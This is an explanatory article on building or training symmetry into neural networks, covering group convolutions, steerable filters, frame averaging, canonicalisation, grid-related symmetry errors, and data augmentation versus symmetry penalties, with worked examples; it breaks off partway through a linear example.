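# Imposing symmetry on neural networks through training, and whether it holds off the training distribution

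## What are invariance and equivariance, and what does it mean to impose them?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by reducing the network's errors on a collection of examples. Many tasks have symmetries: when the input is changed in a certain way, we know in advance how the correct output should change, if at all. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a quarter-turn. An ordinary network does not automatically respect such a symmetry. Its designers can build the symmetry into the network's structure or try to teach it through training, and the two approaches differ in what they guarantee on inputs unlike the training data. The terms for describing this difference come from group theory.

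### Groups, orbits and the two kinds of symmetry

We can rotate a square image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These four rotations form a group, which is a set of transformations where applying any two in succession gives another member of the set (90 degrees and then 180 make 270), one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Composition must also be associative, so how we bracket a chain of rotations doesn't affect the result.

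A group action is the rule by which the group's members move particular objects, here images. The notation gx means the image x after transformation g. The do-nothing element must leave x unchanged, and applying one element after another must have the same effect as applying their composite once. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions that the group produces from it. Under quarter-turns, most images have an orbit of four. A letter S that looks the same after a half-turn has an orbit of two, and a blank square has an orbit of one.

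Now consider two networks that receive the image. One is a classifier, and its label should stay the same however the image lies. The other produces a segmentation map, which assigns each pixel to a category such as "cat" or "background", and that map should turn along with the image. The classifier should be invariant and the segmentation network equivariant:

- Invariance: f(gx) = f(x)
- Equivariance: f(gx) = g f(x)

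Both equations must hold for every g in the group and every input x. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. A clockwise quarter-turn puts c and a in the top row and d and b in the bottom row. The sum of the pixels is invariant because turning only reorders the terms. Doubling every pixel is equivariant because doubling and then turning gives the same image as turning and then doubling. A function that returns the top-left pixel is neither, because it returns a before the turn and c after it.

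In the second equation, g acts on the input on one side and on the output on the other, and these can lie in different spaces. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of segmentation, where the input has three colour channels and the output has one channel per category. The action on the output can also be trivial, meaning that every g leaves the output unchanged. Then g f(x) equals f(x), and the equation for equivariance becomes the equation for invariance, so invariance is a special case of equivariance.

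If each layer of a network is equivariant, and each layer's output action matches the next layer's input action, the whole network is equivariant. *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists this property among the main attractions of equivariance. Designers of invariant classifiers usually use it by stacking equivariant layers and finishing with one invariant step, such as an average over all positions.

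The choice of group depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* points out that a mirror image of a tissue slide under a microscope is an equally good sample, because the slide could have been inserted the other way up, whereas reflecting a road sign can change its meaning.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a symmetry that holds for every setting of the weights, so training can change what the network computes but cannot break the symmetry. A soft constraint is a symmetry that training encourages but the network can still violate. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) makes a similar distinction in current practice between equivariant architectures and equivariance constraints in the optimisation.

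The two main ways to impose a hard constraint are weight tying and group averaging. Weight tying forces certain weights to be equal or related, so that each layer is equivariant. Group averaging can be applied to any network. It runs the network on every transformed version of the input, undoes the corresponding transformation on each output, and takes the mean.

The training methods do not change the architecture. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly transformed copies of the examples, with labels transformed to match. A symmetry penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows when the outputs on transformed inputs break the required relation. An explicit constraint requires the optimiser to satisfy the symmetry condition while it lowers the loss.

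Since a soft constraint permits violations, one needs to measure them. The obvious measure is the size of the difference between f(gx) and g f(x). Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, object that this error depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten reduces the error tenfold without making the network more symmetric. They therefore divide the error by the size of the input and by the size of the network's local response to changes in the input. They also note that augmentation and penalties give no guarantee about a network's equivariance after training. Their own method is an intermediate case, in which the structure of a layer permits violations but limits their size.

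The four-pixel image shows why a guarantee might matter. Suppose the network is a single weighted sum of a, b, c and d. The sum is invariant to turns on all images only if the four weights are equal. Weight tying uses the same weight for all four pixels, so the sum is invariant whatever that weight's value. Augmentation leaves the four weights free to differ and relies on the data to make them equal.

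Now suppose that in every training image the two diagonals happen to be equally bright, so that a + d = b + c. Quarter-turns preserve this property, so the augmented images have it too. Give the pixels a, b, c and d the weights 1 + t, 1 − t, 1 − t and 1 + t. The output is

a + b + c + d + t(a + d − b − c),

and on the training images the last term is zero whatever t may be. The augmented loss therefore has the same value for every t, and so does a symmetry penalty computed on those images. Plain gradient descent leaves t at its random starting value. On an image with unequal diagonals, a quarter-turn flips the sign of the last term and the output changes. The network was perfectly invariant on its training data and is not invariant here. Real networks are nonlinear and real images are less tidy, so how often something like this happens is a matter for experiment.

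### Origins

Both approaches are decades old. The best-known early case of weight tying is the convolutional network, in which the symmetry is a shift of the image. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, presented at the 1989 NIPS conference, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues reasoned that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. Each first-layer feature map had 576 units, which shared the same 26 weights but each took input from a different 5-by-5 patch of the image. Shifting the input therefore shifted the activity on the map but otherwise left it unchanged, which is equivariance. The averaging layers that followed added a degree of invariance. Because of weight sharing, the network had only 2,578 independent parameters for its 98,442 connections. Le Cun and colleagues traced weight sharing to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams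 in 1986, and likened their network's alternation of feature and averaging layers to Fukushima and Miyake's Neocognitron of 1982.

The training-based methods developed over the next few years. By the 1991 NIPS conference, adding distorted copies of images to the training set was already an established technique, for which Simard, Victorri and colleagues cited a 1990 paper by Henry Baird in *Tangent Prop*. They objected that the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information, which slows learning. They instead penalised derivatives, pushing towards zero the rate at which the output changes as the input begins to rotate, shift or stretch. On a small test problem, this method reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training set, compared with 8,000 for training with distorted copies. The penalty applies only to small transformations around the training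 examples, so it is a weaker requirement than invariance under a whole group.

Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, generalised the idea to any known property of the target function, which he called a hint. For an invariance hint, the learning algorithm draws a pair of inputs that should receive the same output and penalises the squared difference between the two outputs. This penalty does not depend on the correct output, so the inputs need not be labelled. Abu-Mostafa noted that "the full benefit of the hint is realized" when the invariance can feasibly be built in directly, and proposed learning from hints for the remaining cases.

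A third line of work began with the recognition of solid objects. In *Recognition and Structure from One 2D Model View*, a 1992 MIT memo, Poggio and Vetter proved that a single view of a mirror-symmetric object is enough to recognise it, barring accidental viewpoints. In *3D Object Recognition*, from December 1992, Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff called the views that an object's symmetry supplies "virtual views". Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998) used the broader term "virtual examples" in *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, which treats them as a way to enlarge a training set that is too small.

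In *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (1994), Leen listed the main ways to impose invariance: sharing weights, training on transformed examples, and adding a penalty to the training loss. Leen also worked out when the last two are equivalent.

### Three ways to leave the training data

The phrase "off the training distribution" covers at least three situations, and a network can cope with one and fail in another.

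The first is new inputs: familiar transformations, applied to inputs unlike the training data. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained networks on handwritten digits in all four orientations and then tested them on images that drifted by degrees from digits to articles of clothing. The quarter-turns stayed the same throughout and only the pictures changed. (They left out the digit 9, which a rotated 6 resembles.)

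The second is new transformations, those in the group that were absent from training. A network might train on digits tilted by up to 30 degrees and then meet one lying on its side. If different types of transformation are counted as members of one larger group, the question is also whether invariance to one type carries over to another. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021), networks became invariant to a type of transformation only when they trained on that type, except that invariance carried over between contrast and brightness.

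In the third case, new combinations, the network has seen both the transformation and the class of object in training, but never together. Perin (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trains networks on some classes at every rotation and others at only some rotations, then tests whether they classify the second group correctly at the missing rotations. Ordinary datasets produce a milder version of this problem by accident. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, point to datasets with a few large classes and many small ones, where only the large classes have enough examples for a network to learn that, say, lighting is irrelevant.

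Networks can also misclassify new combinations of category and transformation because the transformation can become a clue to the category. For example, if only faces are blurred in training, blur is evidence of a face. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, transformed the training images of some categories but not others. When tested on transformed images from the other categories, the networks mostly assigned them to categories that had been transformed in training.

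### Symmetric and accurate are different properties

For each of these shifts, we can test whether the network is still symmetric and whether its answers are still right. Equivariance error tests symmetry by comparing the network's outputs with each other, which requires no labels, while accuracy compares the outputs with the correct answers.

A function can be exactly invariant and still be inaccurate. A constant function f(x) = c satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for any group and any input, including inputs outside the training distribution, but as a classifier with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten. The same is true of equivariance. A segmentation network that marks every pixel "background" satisfies f(gx) = g f(x) exactly for quarter-turns, because its output map looks the same after any quarter-turn, but it doesn't identify any objects.

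Constant solutions are a practical problem in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, often by producing matching representations for two altered views of one image. A network that maps every image to the same point matches them perfectly. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) calls avoiding this collapse a fundamental challenge for most such objectives, and *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that the constant encoder reaches zero training loss. A milder form of collapse can appear under a symmetry penalty. Moskalev and colleagues found that networks trained with such a penalty became less sensitive to all kinds of changes in the input and lost some accuracy.

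A network can also be accurate without being symmetric. In the same experiments, networks trained by augmentation labelled digits well in all four orientations, but their raw scores changed considerably between orientations. A label is correct as long as the right class scores highest, so the scores can change a lot without affecting the label.

A symmetry can also be exact and wrong for the task. A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a classifier that is invariant under half-turns must give both the same label and get one of them wrong. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) therefore distinguishes the model's symmetry from that of the function it has to fit. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) tested the mismatch on spiral-shaped point clouds, using a network whose output could not depend on a point's height. When the label depended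 on height in most of the data, the network's accuracy was below about 70%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

When the symmetry does fit the task, an exactly invariant network that labels the upright image correctly also labels the other three orientations correctly, even those absent from training, because it gives the whole orbit one label. Exact invariance therefore handles new transformations and new combinations wherever the network can already classify some version of the image. It helps much less with new inputs. An exactly invariant digit classifier that labels a picture of an ankle boot as a 7 will do so in all four orientations, with an equivariance error of zero.

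## How can an architecture guarantee a symmetry?

Most of a neural network's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. We can guarantee a symmetry by restricting W so that the layer is equivariant for every value of the weights that remain free. To find the restriction, we write the group action as matrices too. The matrix ρ(g) applies the transformation g to the layer's input, and ρ'(g) applies it to the output. Transforming before the layer must then have the same effect as transforming after it, a condition that Rahman and Yeh (2025), in *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing*, state for a general group:

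W ρ(g) = ρ'(g) W for every g.

### Solving the condition

The smallest interesting case has two inputs, two outputs and a group whose only non-trivial member swaps the two numbers in each pair. Let W have rows (a, b) and (c, d). Swapping the inputs before applying W has the same effect as exchanging its columns, which gives rows (b, a) and (d, c). Swapping the outputs instead has the same effect as exchanging its rows, which gives (c, d) and (a, b). The symmetry requires these two matrices to be equal, so c = b and d = a, and W must have rows (a, b) and (b, a).

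This is called weight tying. The layer has four connections but only two free weights, each used in two places. During training, the gradient for a is the sum of the gradients from its two places, so both copies change together.

The same method works for larger groups. If two matrices satisfy the condition, so do their sum and their multiples, so designers can solve for a basis of allowed matrices once and then learn the coefficients during training. For the swap, the basis is the identity matrix, with coefficient a, and the swap matrix, with coefficient b. *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* (Finzi, Welling and Wilson, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds these layers for any group of matrices, and applies it to unusual examples such as the group of Rubik's cube moves.

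The constants a network adds, called biases, and the nonlinear functions it applies between linear layers must also respect the symmetry. For the swap, both outputs need the same bias. The function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, respects the swap because it acts on each number separately and a swap only reorders them. But ReLU breaks the symmetry when the features are vectors that rotate. A half-turn takes the vector (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which ReLU changes to (0, 0), whereas applying ReLU first and then turning gives (−1, 0). Networks with rotating features need a different nonlinearity, such as one that changes a vector's length but not its direction.

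Stacking equivariant layers keeps the symmetry, as two layers show:

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)),

and the same step carries g through any number of further layers.

### Group convolution for quarter-turns

An ordinary convolutional layer slides one small filter over the image, multiplying the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adding up the results. This makes the layer equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, since a filter that responds to a horizontal edge does not respond when the same edge is vertical. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended the construction to the group p4, which contains all combinations of shifts and 90-degree rotations.

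The first layer takes a filter, say with 3 by 3 weights, and rotates it to get versions in all four orientations. On a square grid, these rotations only rearrange the nine weights. The layer slides each version over the image, producing four maps, one per orientation. Suppose the original filter responds to an edge that is bright above and dark below. After the image makes a clockwise quarter-turn, the bright side is on the right, and the filter rotated clockwise by 90 degrees responds to the edge instead of the original, at the corresponding position. In general, when the image makes a quarter-turn, each map makes a quarter-turn and also moves one place along the cycle of four.

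The second layer receives four maps instead of one image, so its filter needs four planes of weights, one for each orientation. Turning this filter means turning every plane and moving the planes one place along the cycle. The layer again applies all four versions of the filter, summing over positions and planes, and produces four maps that follow the same rule as the first layer's maps. All later layers work the same way.

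The proof treats a position and an orientation together as one group element h. If f is the input and ψ the filter, the output at g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). We can then relabel h as uh, because multiplying every member of the group by u reaches each member exactly once:

Σₕ f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g).

The right-hand side is the original output transformed by u, as equivariance requires. The four maps from one filter must share a bias. ReLU preserves equivariance because a rotation only moves values from place to place.

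The last step depends on the task. Taking the largest value over the four orientations at each position leaves a single map that rotates with the image, which suits segmentation. Pooling over positions as well gives an invariant output for classification. Pooling over orientations in earlier layers discards the orientation of each feature, so later layers can't distinguish parallel strokes from perpendicular ones. On a benchmark of randomly rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling's ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. A p4 network that pooled over orientations after every layer reached 3.21%, and one that pooled over them only after the last convolution reached 2.28%.

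A group convolution takes about as much computation as an ordinary convolution with four times as many filters. Its main weakness is that it needs a copy of the filter for each orientation, which is impractical for large groups and impossible for continuous rotations.

### Steerable filters and tensor features

Steerable filters avoid storing a copy for every angle. For example, one filter can measure how quickly brightness changes from left to right, and another can measure the change from bottom to top. To measure the change in any direction θ, we multiply the first response by cos θ and the second by sin θ and add them. Two stored numbers per position are therefore enough to compute the response at any angle.

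*Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) builds more detailed filters from circular harmonics, which are patterns of the form τ(r)e^(ikφ). Here r and φ are the distance and angle from the filter's centre, τ is a profile along the radius, and k is the number of times the pattern repeats around the circle. Rotating such a pattern by θ only multiplies it by the complex number e^(−ikθ). Training sets how much of each harmonic goes into a filter.

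The linear-layer condition now becomes a condition on the filter. If κ(x) is the matrix of filter weights at position x, *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) requires

κ(gx) = ρ_out(g) κ(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹),

where ρ_in and ρ_out describe how the features at a single point change under g. When input and output are both plain brightness values, a rotation moves them but leaves the values alone. The condition then says κ(gx) = κ(x), so the filter must consist of concentric rings, and it responds equally to horizontal and vertical edges. If the output is a vector, the filter can be directional, as in the brightness example. This is why steerable networks carry vectors and other structured features through their layers. Group convolution fits the same scheme: *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (2023) shows that a p4 convolution is a steerable convolution whose feature at each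 point is a list of four numbers that a turn moves around in a cycle.

Data in three dimensions, such as the positions of atoms in a molecule, need more types of feature. An energy is a scalar and doesn't change when the molecule rotates, while a force is a vector and rotates with it. Each basic type has an order ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, so scalars have one, vectors have three and the next type has five. A rotation mixes the components within a feature but never mixes features of different types.

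In three dimensions, each filter is a spherical harmonic, the equivalent on a sphere of a circular harmonic, multiplied by a learned function of distance. To pass information from one atom to another, a layer multiplies the components of the first atom's feature by those of a spherical harmonic for the direction between them. It then combines the products into features of the basic types by a fixed rule, the Clebsch–Gordan decomposition. Two vectors have nine products of components. One combination of these is the dot product, a scalar. Three others make up the cross product, a vector, and the remaining five form a feature of order 2. Training can give each of these blocks its own weight, but not each component within a block, because a rotation mixes the components.

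The algebra can make it hard to see what such a layer computes. Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, derive the same equations by matching one filter against the input at every position and in every rotation. This applies the idea behind group convolution to a continuous range of angles. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, note that the products of tensor features in these layers take a lot of computation, and that designers must build a custom architecture for each group action.

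### Wrappers around an ordinary network

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and make the symmetry a property of how we use it. The simplest such wrapper is group averaging, introduced earlier. For any network Φ and a finite group G with |G| members, define

Ψ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g Φ(g⁻¹x).

To prove that Ψ is equivariant, we transform the input by u:

Ψ(ux) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g Φ(g⁻¹ux).

Now write h = u⁻¹g, so that g = uh and g⁻¹u = h⁻¹. As g runs through the group, h does too, and the sum becomes

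Ψ(ux) = (1/|G|) Σₕ uh Φ(h⁻¹x) = u Ψ(x).

The last step can move u outside the sum because u acts linearly on the output. For an invariant output, u leaves it unchanged, so Ψ(ux) = Ψ(x).

In the four-pixel example, averaging over the four turns replaces the weights 1 + t, 1 − t, 1 − t and 1 + t with their mean, which is 1, so the term in t disappears whatever value t has after training. Averaging also leaves an already equivariant function unchanged, so the wrapper doesn't rule out any correct solution.

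Averaging over a group requires one run of the network per group member. Four runs may be acceptable, but ten objects have 3,628,800 possible orders, and there are infinitely many continuous rotations. We could average over a random sample instead, but this gives up exact symmetry, as Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*.

Puny and colleagues instead average over a small set of transformations, called a frame, that depends on the input. The proof for group averaging still works as long as transforming the input by u transforms its frame F(x) in the same way, so that F(ux) = uF(x). For a cloud of points, they place the origin at the centre of the cloud and align the coordinate axes with the directions in which it is most and least spread out. Each axis can point either way, which leaves eight choices in three dimensions,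 or four if reflections are excluded. Averaging eight runs of the network therefore gives exact symmetry under an infinite group. But the axes are undefined when the cloud is equally spread out in two directions. This almost never happens with random points but does with regular shapes such as a cube. A frame must also be at least as large as the set of transformations that leave the input unchanged, so highly symmetric inputs need large frames.

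Canonicalisation goes further and uses a single transformation. A function c estimates the input's pose, the wrapper undoes that pose, and an ordinary network p processes the result:

f(x) = c(x) p(c(x)⁻¹x).

If c is equivariant, so that c(ux) = u c(x), then x and ux have the same standard pose. The network p therefore receives the same input for both, and u appears only in the factor outside p. Sorting a list of numbers is a canonicalisation for reorderings. For images, *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes a learned version that passes every rotated copy of the image through a small network and chooses an orientation by comparing each output with a reference vector. The small network doesn't have to be equivariant itself, because rotating the image only reorders the copies.

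The main network then runs only once, and it can be one that someone else has already trained. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) compared canonicalisation with rotation augmentation for a pretrained classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Augmentation over all angles gave 94.9% accuracy on the original test images and 90.1% on rotated ones, while canonicalisation gave 93.3% and 93.0%.

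Canonicalisation has trouble with inputs that are themselves symmetric. A letter S looks the same after a half-turn h, so hx = x and c(hx) must equal c(x), but equivariance requires c(hx) = h c(x), which is a different pose. As *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) explains, no equivariant c exists for such inputs, and the usual remedy is to accept a pose that is correct up to one of the input's own symmetries. This is harmless for a classifier, because either pose of the S gives the same picture, but a segmentation map could come back upside down. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) draws the pose at random from a learned distribution, which restores equivariance for all inputs, but only on average over the draws.

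A more serious problem is that a tiny change in the input can make the standard pose jump. Suppose we rotate a flat cloud of points about a fixed centre so that its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If that point is very near the centre, moving it slightly to the other side turns the whole standardised cloud by 180 degrees. The network then receives a very different input and may give a very different output. Dym and colleagues proved that, for rotations of point clouds with at least as many points as dimensions, every canonicalisation is discontinuous somewhere. Frames don't solve the problem either. In two dimensions, no finite frame keeps every continuous network continuous under rotation, and for reorderings of points only the average over the full group does so.

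Dym and colleagues solve this by weighting the members of the frame, so that a pose's weight falls gradually to zero before the pose drops out. For n points in three dimensions, at most n(n − 1) weighted rotations are enough. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead uses the pose that scores highest under the main network. The best pose can still jump, but the best score does not, because the old and new poses have equal scores at the point where they switch.

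### What the guarantee covers

None of these proofs depends on the training data or the values of the weights. The network is therefore symmetric before and throughout training, and on every input, including random noise, except the symmetric inputs on which some frames and canonicalisers fail.

The proofs assume that every layer meets its condition and that the transformations combine exactly as the group requires. Image networks often break one of these assumptions.

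### Pixel grids and discrete rotations

A quarter-turn moves each pixel of a square image exactly onto a pixel position, but a 45-degree rotation doesn't, so the software has to estimate new pixel values by interpolating between the old ones. This blurs the image slightly. Two 45-degree rotations in a row blur it twice, so the result differs from an exact quarter-turn. The rotations therefore don't strictly form a group action on the grid, and the relabelling step in the proofs fails.

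Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the resulting error in a rotation-equivariant network on images of digits. The error was zero at 90 degrees, but at about 115 degrees the two sides of the equivariance equation differed by 13% of the size of the output. Point clouds don't have this problem, because a rotation acts directly on their coordinates, without interpolation.

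Finer grids help reduce the error of a steerable layer, on which Kundu and Kondor prove an upper bound. The interpolation terms in the bound vanish for shifts by whole pixels and for quarter-turns in the plane. Another term comes from sampling the filter's continuous range of angles at a finite number of points. Doubling the number of samples halves this term if the layer uses linear interpolation, but not if it copies the nearest pixel. In three dimensions, even some quarter-turns are inexact, because the usual grid of angles on a sphere has poles that move under a turn about a horizontal axis.

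Designers often replace the continuous group of rotations with a finite subgroup. Rahman and Yeh used networks built for 24 rotations, spaced 15 degrees apart. One such network classified 97.7% of the original test digits correctly, but its accuracy was only 83.5% when Rahman and Yeh tested every digit at 36 angles, spaced 10 degrees apart. Only 12 of those angles belong to the network's group, and only four of the 12 are exact on a pixel grid.

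Rahman and Yeh also reduced the number of orientations inside the network to save memory. Accuracy over the 36 angles stayed at about 80% when they kept 12 or 8 of the 24 orientations, but fell to 51% when they kept 6. This is likely because the set of 6, spaced 60 degrees apart, doesn't include the quarter-turn, whereas the sets of 12 and 8 do. Smoothing across orientations before discarding any raised accuracy with 6 only to 52%.

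### Striding, aliasing and padding

Even the shift symmetry of ordinary convolutional networks is usually inexact. The main reason is striding, in which a layer saves computation by computing its output only at some positions, such as every second one. For example, a feature detector may respond only when an object part is exactly at its centre. A layer with a stride of two records the response if the part is on an even-numbered pixel, but if the image moves by one pixel, the response falls on an odd-numbered position, which the layer skips.

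Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how much this matters. In one test, they shrank photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by a single pixel, which changed the top prediction of some networks in nearly 30% of cases. The strides in a deep network multiply, and in one of the networks their product was 60 both horizontally and vertically. Exact invariance then holds only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60 pixels, which is true of one in 3,600 possible shifts.

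The sampling theorem of signal processing gives a condition for safe striding. We can recover a signal from its samples if we sample at least twice as often as its fastest component oscillates. If we sample more coarsely, fast variations show up as false slow ones, an effect called aliasing. Azulay and Weiss prove that when a feature map satisfies the theorem's condition, its sum over the sampled positions doesn't change when the image shifts. This suggests removing the fast variations by blurring each map before striding.

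Blurring is enough in a purely linear system, but nonlinear functions can bring the fast variations back. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, two signals each contain a single spike, one position apart. After blurring and sampling at every second position, they become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. If the next step sets all values below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. When photographs were of an unfamiliar size, networks with built-in blurring still changed their prediction after a one-pixel shift in about 15% of cases. A small network without striding was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes not used in training, and about as accurate as a similar network with striding. Azulay and Weiss think this approach takes too much computation for large images.

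Striding can break quarter-turns as well. Cohen and Welling show that a strided layer is equivariant only to a subgroup, which for p4 and a stride of two contains turns about a sampled pixel and shifts by even numbers of pixels. The centre of an image with an even width lies between pixels, so turning the image about its centre is not in that subgroup. For example, in a row of four pixels numbered 0 to 3, a stride of two keeps 0 and 2. If we reverse the row, those positions hold the old pixels 3 and 1, so the layer's output comes from entirely different pixels. With five pixels, the layer keeps 0, 2 and 4 in either case.

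The edges of the image also cause errors. Near the border, part of the filter hangs over the edge, and networks usually fill the gap with zeros. When an object moves towards the border, zeros replace some of its surroundings and the responses change. This is why Cohen and Welling describe convolution as equivariant to shifts only "up to edge-effects". An equal margin of zeros on all four sides doesn't break equivariance to quarter-turns about the centre, because the turn leaves the margin unchanged.

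## How can the training loss teach a symmetry?

A network without equivariant layers or a wrapper can only acquire a symmetry through training, which moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. To teach the symmetry, designers therefore change the loss. Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ, and let ℓ measure the error of one prediction. The ordinary loss is the average error:

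L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Data augmentation changes the examples in this average, while a symmetry penalty keeps them and adds a second term.

### The augmented loss

With augmentation, the average also runs over the group:

L_aug(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_g ℓ(f(gxᵢ), gyᵢ).

E_g is the equally weighted mean over all transformations g in the group. In an invariant task, gyᵢ is yᵢ. The exact mean takes too much computation for a large group, so each training step applies one or a few random transformations to each example.

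*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network with the lowest possible augmented loss need not be symmetric, because augmentation minimises a symmetrised loss without requiring the function to be symmetric. On an invariant task, any function f has the same augmented loss as a second function that applies a fixed transformation u from the group before f, since multiplying every element of the group by u only reorders the group.

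The same thing happens with the single-variable function (t² − 1)². Its value doesn't change when t changes sign, but the sign change swaps its lowest points, 1 and −1, so neither is symmetric. The only symmetric point, t = 0, is a local maximum.

If a symmetric loss has just one lowest point, that point must be symmetric, because transforming it gives a point with the same loss, which can only be the same point. Lyle and colleagues show that for linear models, minimising the augmented loss produces an invariant function if the loss is strictly convex and the inputs span the whole space. Deep networks are nonlinear and their losses are not convex in the weights, so the result doesn't carry over to them.

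Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, studied how the weights change during training. They assume infinitely small training steps, an exact average over the group, an invariant loss and an architecture compatible with the group, such as a convolutional network with square filters for quarter-turns. If the weights are equivariant at the start, the gradient of the augmented loss has no component that would break the symmetry, so training keeps them equivariant. But weights that start slightly off may not return to equivariance, just as t stays at 0, where the slope is zero, but moves to 1 or −1 after the slightest push.

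How much asymmetry augmentation leaves on the training data depends on the error measure. For squared error in an invariant task,

E_g (f(gx) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_g f(gx),

where f̄(x) is the mean output over the orbit of x. The second term is the variance of the output over the orbit. If training brings this loss to zero, the output is therefore constant on the orbit of every training example.

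Classification losses are less strict. With two classes, the usual loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the right class outscores the wrong one. Suppose an image has a margin of 12 when upright and 5 when lying on its side. The losses are about 0.000006 and 0.007, so raising the second margin to match the first would barely reduce the loss. This may help explain how the augmented networks of Moskalev and colleagues could label digits correctly in every orientation while their raw scores varied.

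### The penalised loss

A symmetry penalty measures the asymmetry itself:

L(f) + ν E ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖².

E averages over the training inputs and the transformations, and ν sets the weight of the symmetry penalty. In the example with margins of 12 and 5, the squared difference is 49, so the penalty has a large gradient where the classification loss has almost none. Like Abu-Mostafa's hints, the penalty doesn't require labels.

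Moskalev and colleagues derive this formula from a constrained problem, minimizing the task loss subject to zero invariance error. Replacing the constraint with a penalty makes the problem easy to train, but the designer must choose the penalty's weight, ν. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (Manolache, Chamon and Niepert, 2025) instead keeps the constraint and adjusts its weight during training with Lagrange multipliers.

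Designers must also choose which outputs to compare. A classifier's raw scores determine its class probabilities, but adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so requiring equal scores is stricter than requiring equal probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues tried penalties on both, and the squared difference of the raw scores gave the better overall combination of invariance and accuracy.

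Unlike a low augmented loss, a penalty of zero guarantees that the outputs satisfy the symmetry relation, but only for the inputs and transformations that the penalty averages over. A linear model shows what can happen for other inputs and transformations.

### A linear example

In a hypothetical example, inputs have four coordinates and the model is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x. The group has two members. One does nothing, and the other, g, swaps coordinate 1 with 2 and coordinate 3 with 4. The output should not change when g is applied to the input. The only training input is x = (1, 0, 0, 0), whose swapped copy is gx = (0, 1, 0, 0).

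With a factor of one half for convenience, the penalty is

½(f(x) − f(gx))² = ½(w₁ − w₂)².

Suppose training minimises the penalty alone, starting from w = (2, 0, 3, 1). Gradient descent moves w₁ and w₂ towards each other at equal speed, so their sum stays at 2 and they meet at 1. The other two weights don't appear in the penalty, so they never move. The final weights are (1, 1, 3, 1).

The model is now invariant on its training input, giving both versions a score of 1. But it still gives the new input (0, 0, 1, 0) a score of 3 and its swapped copy (0, 0, 0, 1) a score of 1, as it did before training.

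Moskalev and colleagues give the general solution for a linear network with weight matrix W. Let ε = x − gx and Σ = εεᵀ. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

W(t) = W(0) exp(−Σt).

The matrix exp(−Σt) shrinks the component of the weights along ε and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Here ε = (1, −1, 0, 0), which gives w₁ = 1 + e^(−2t) and w₂ = 1 − e^(−2t). Their difference, 2e^(−2t), shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero in finite time.

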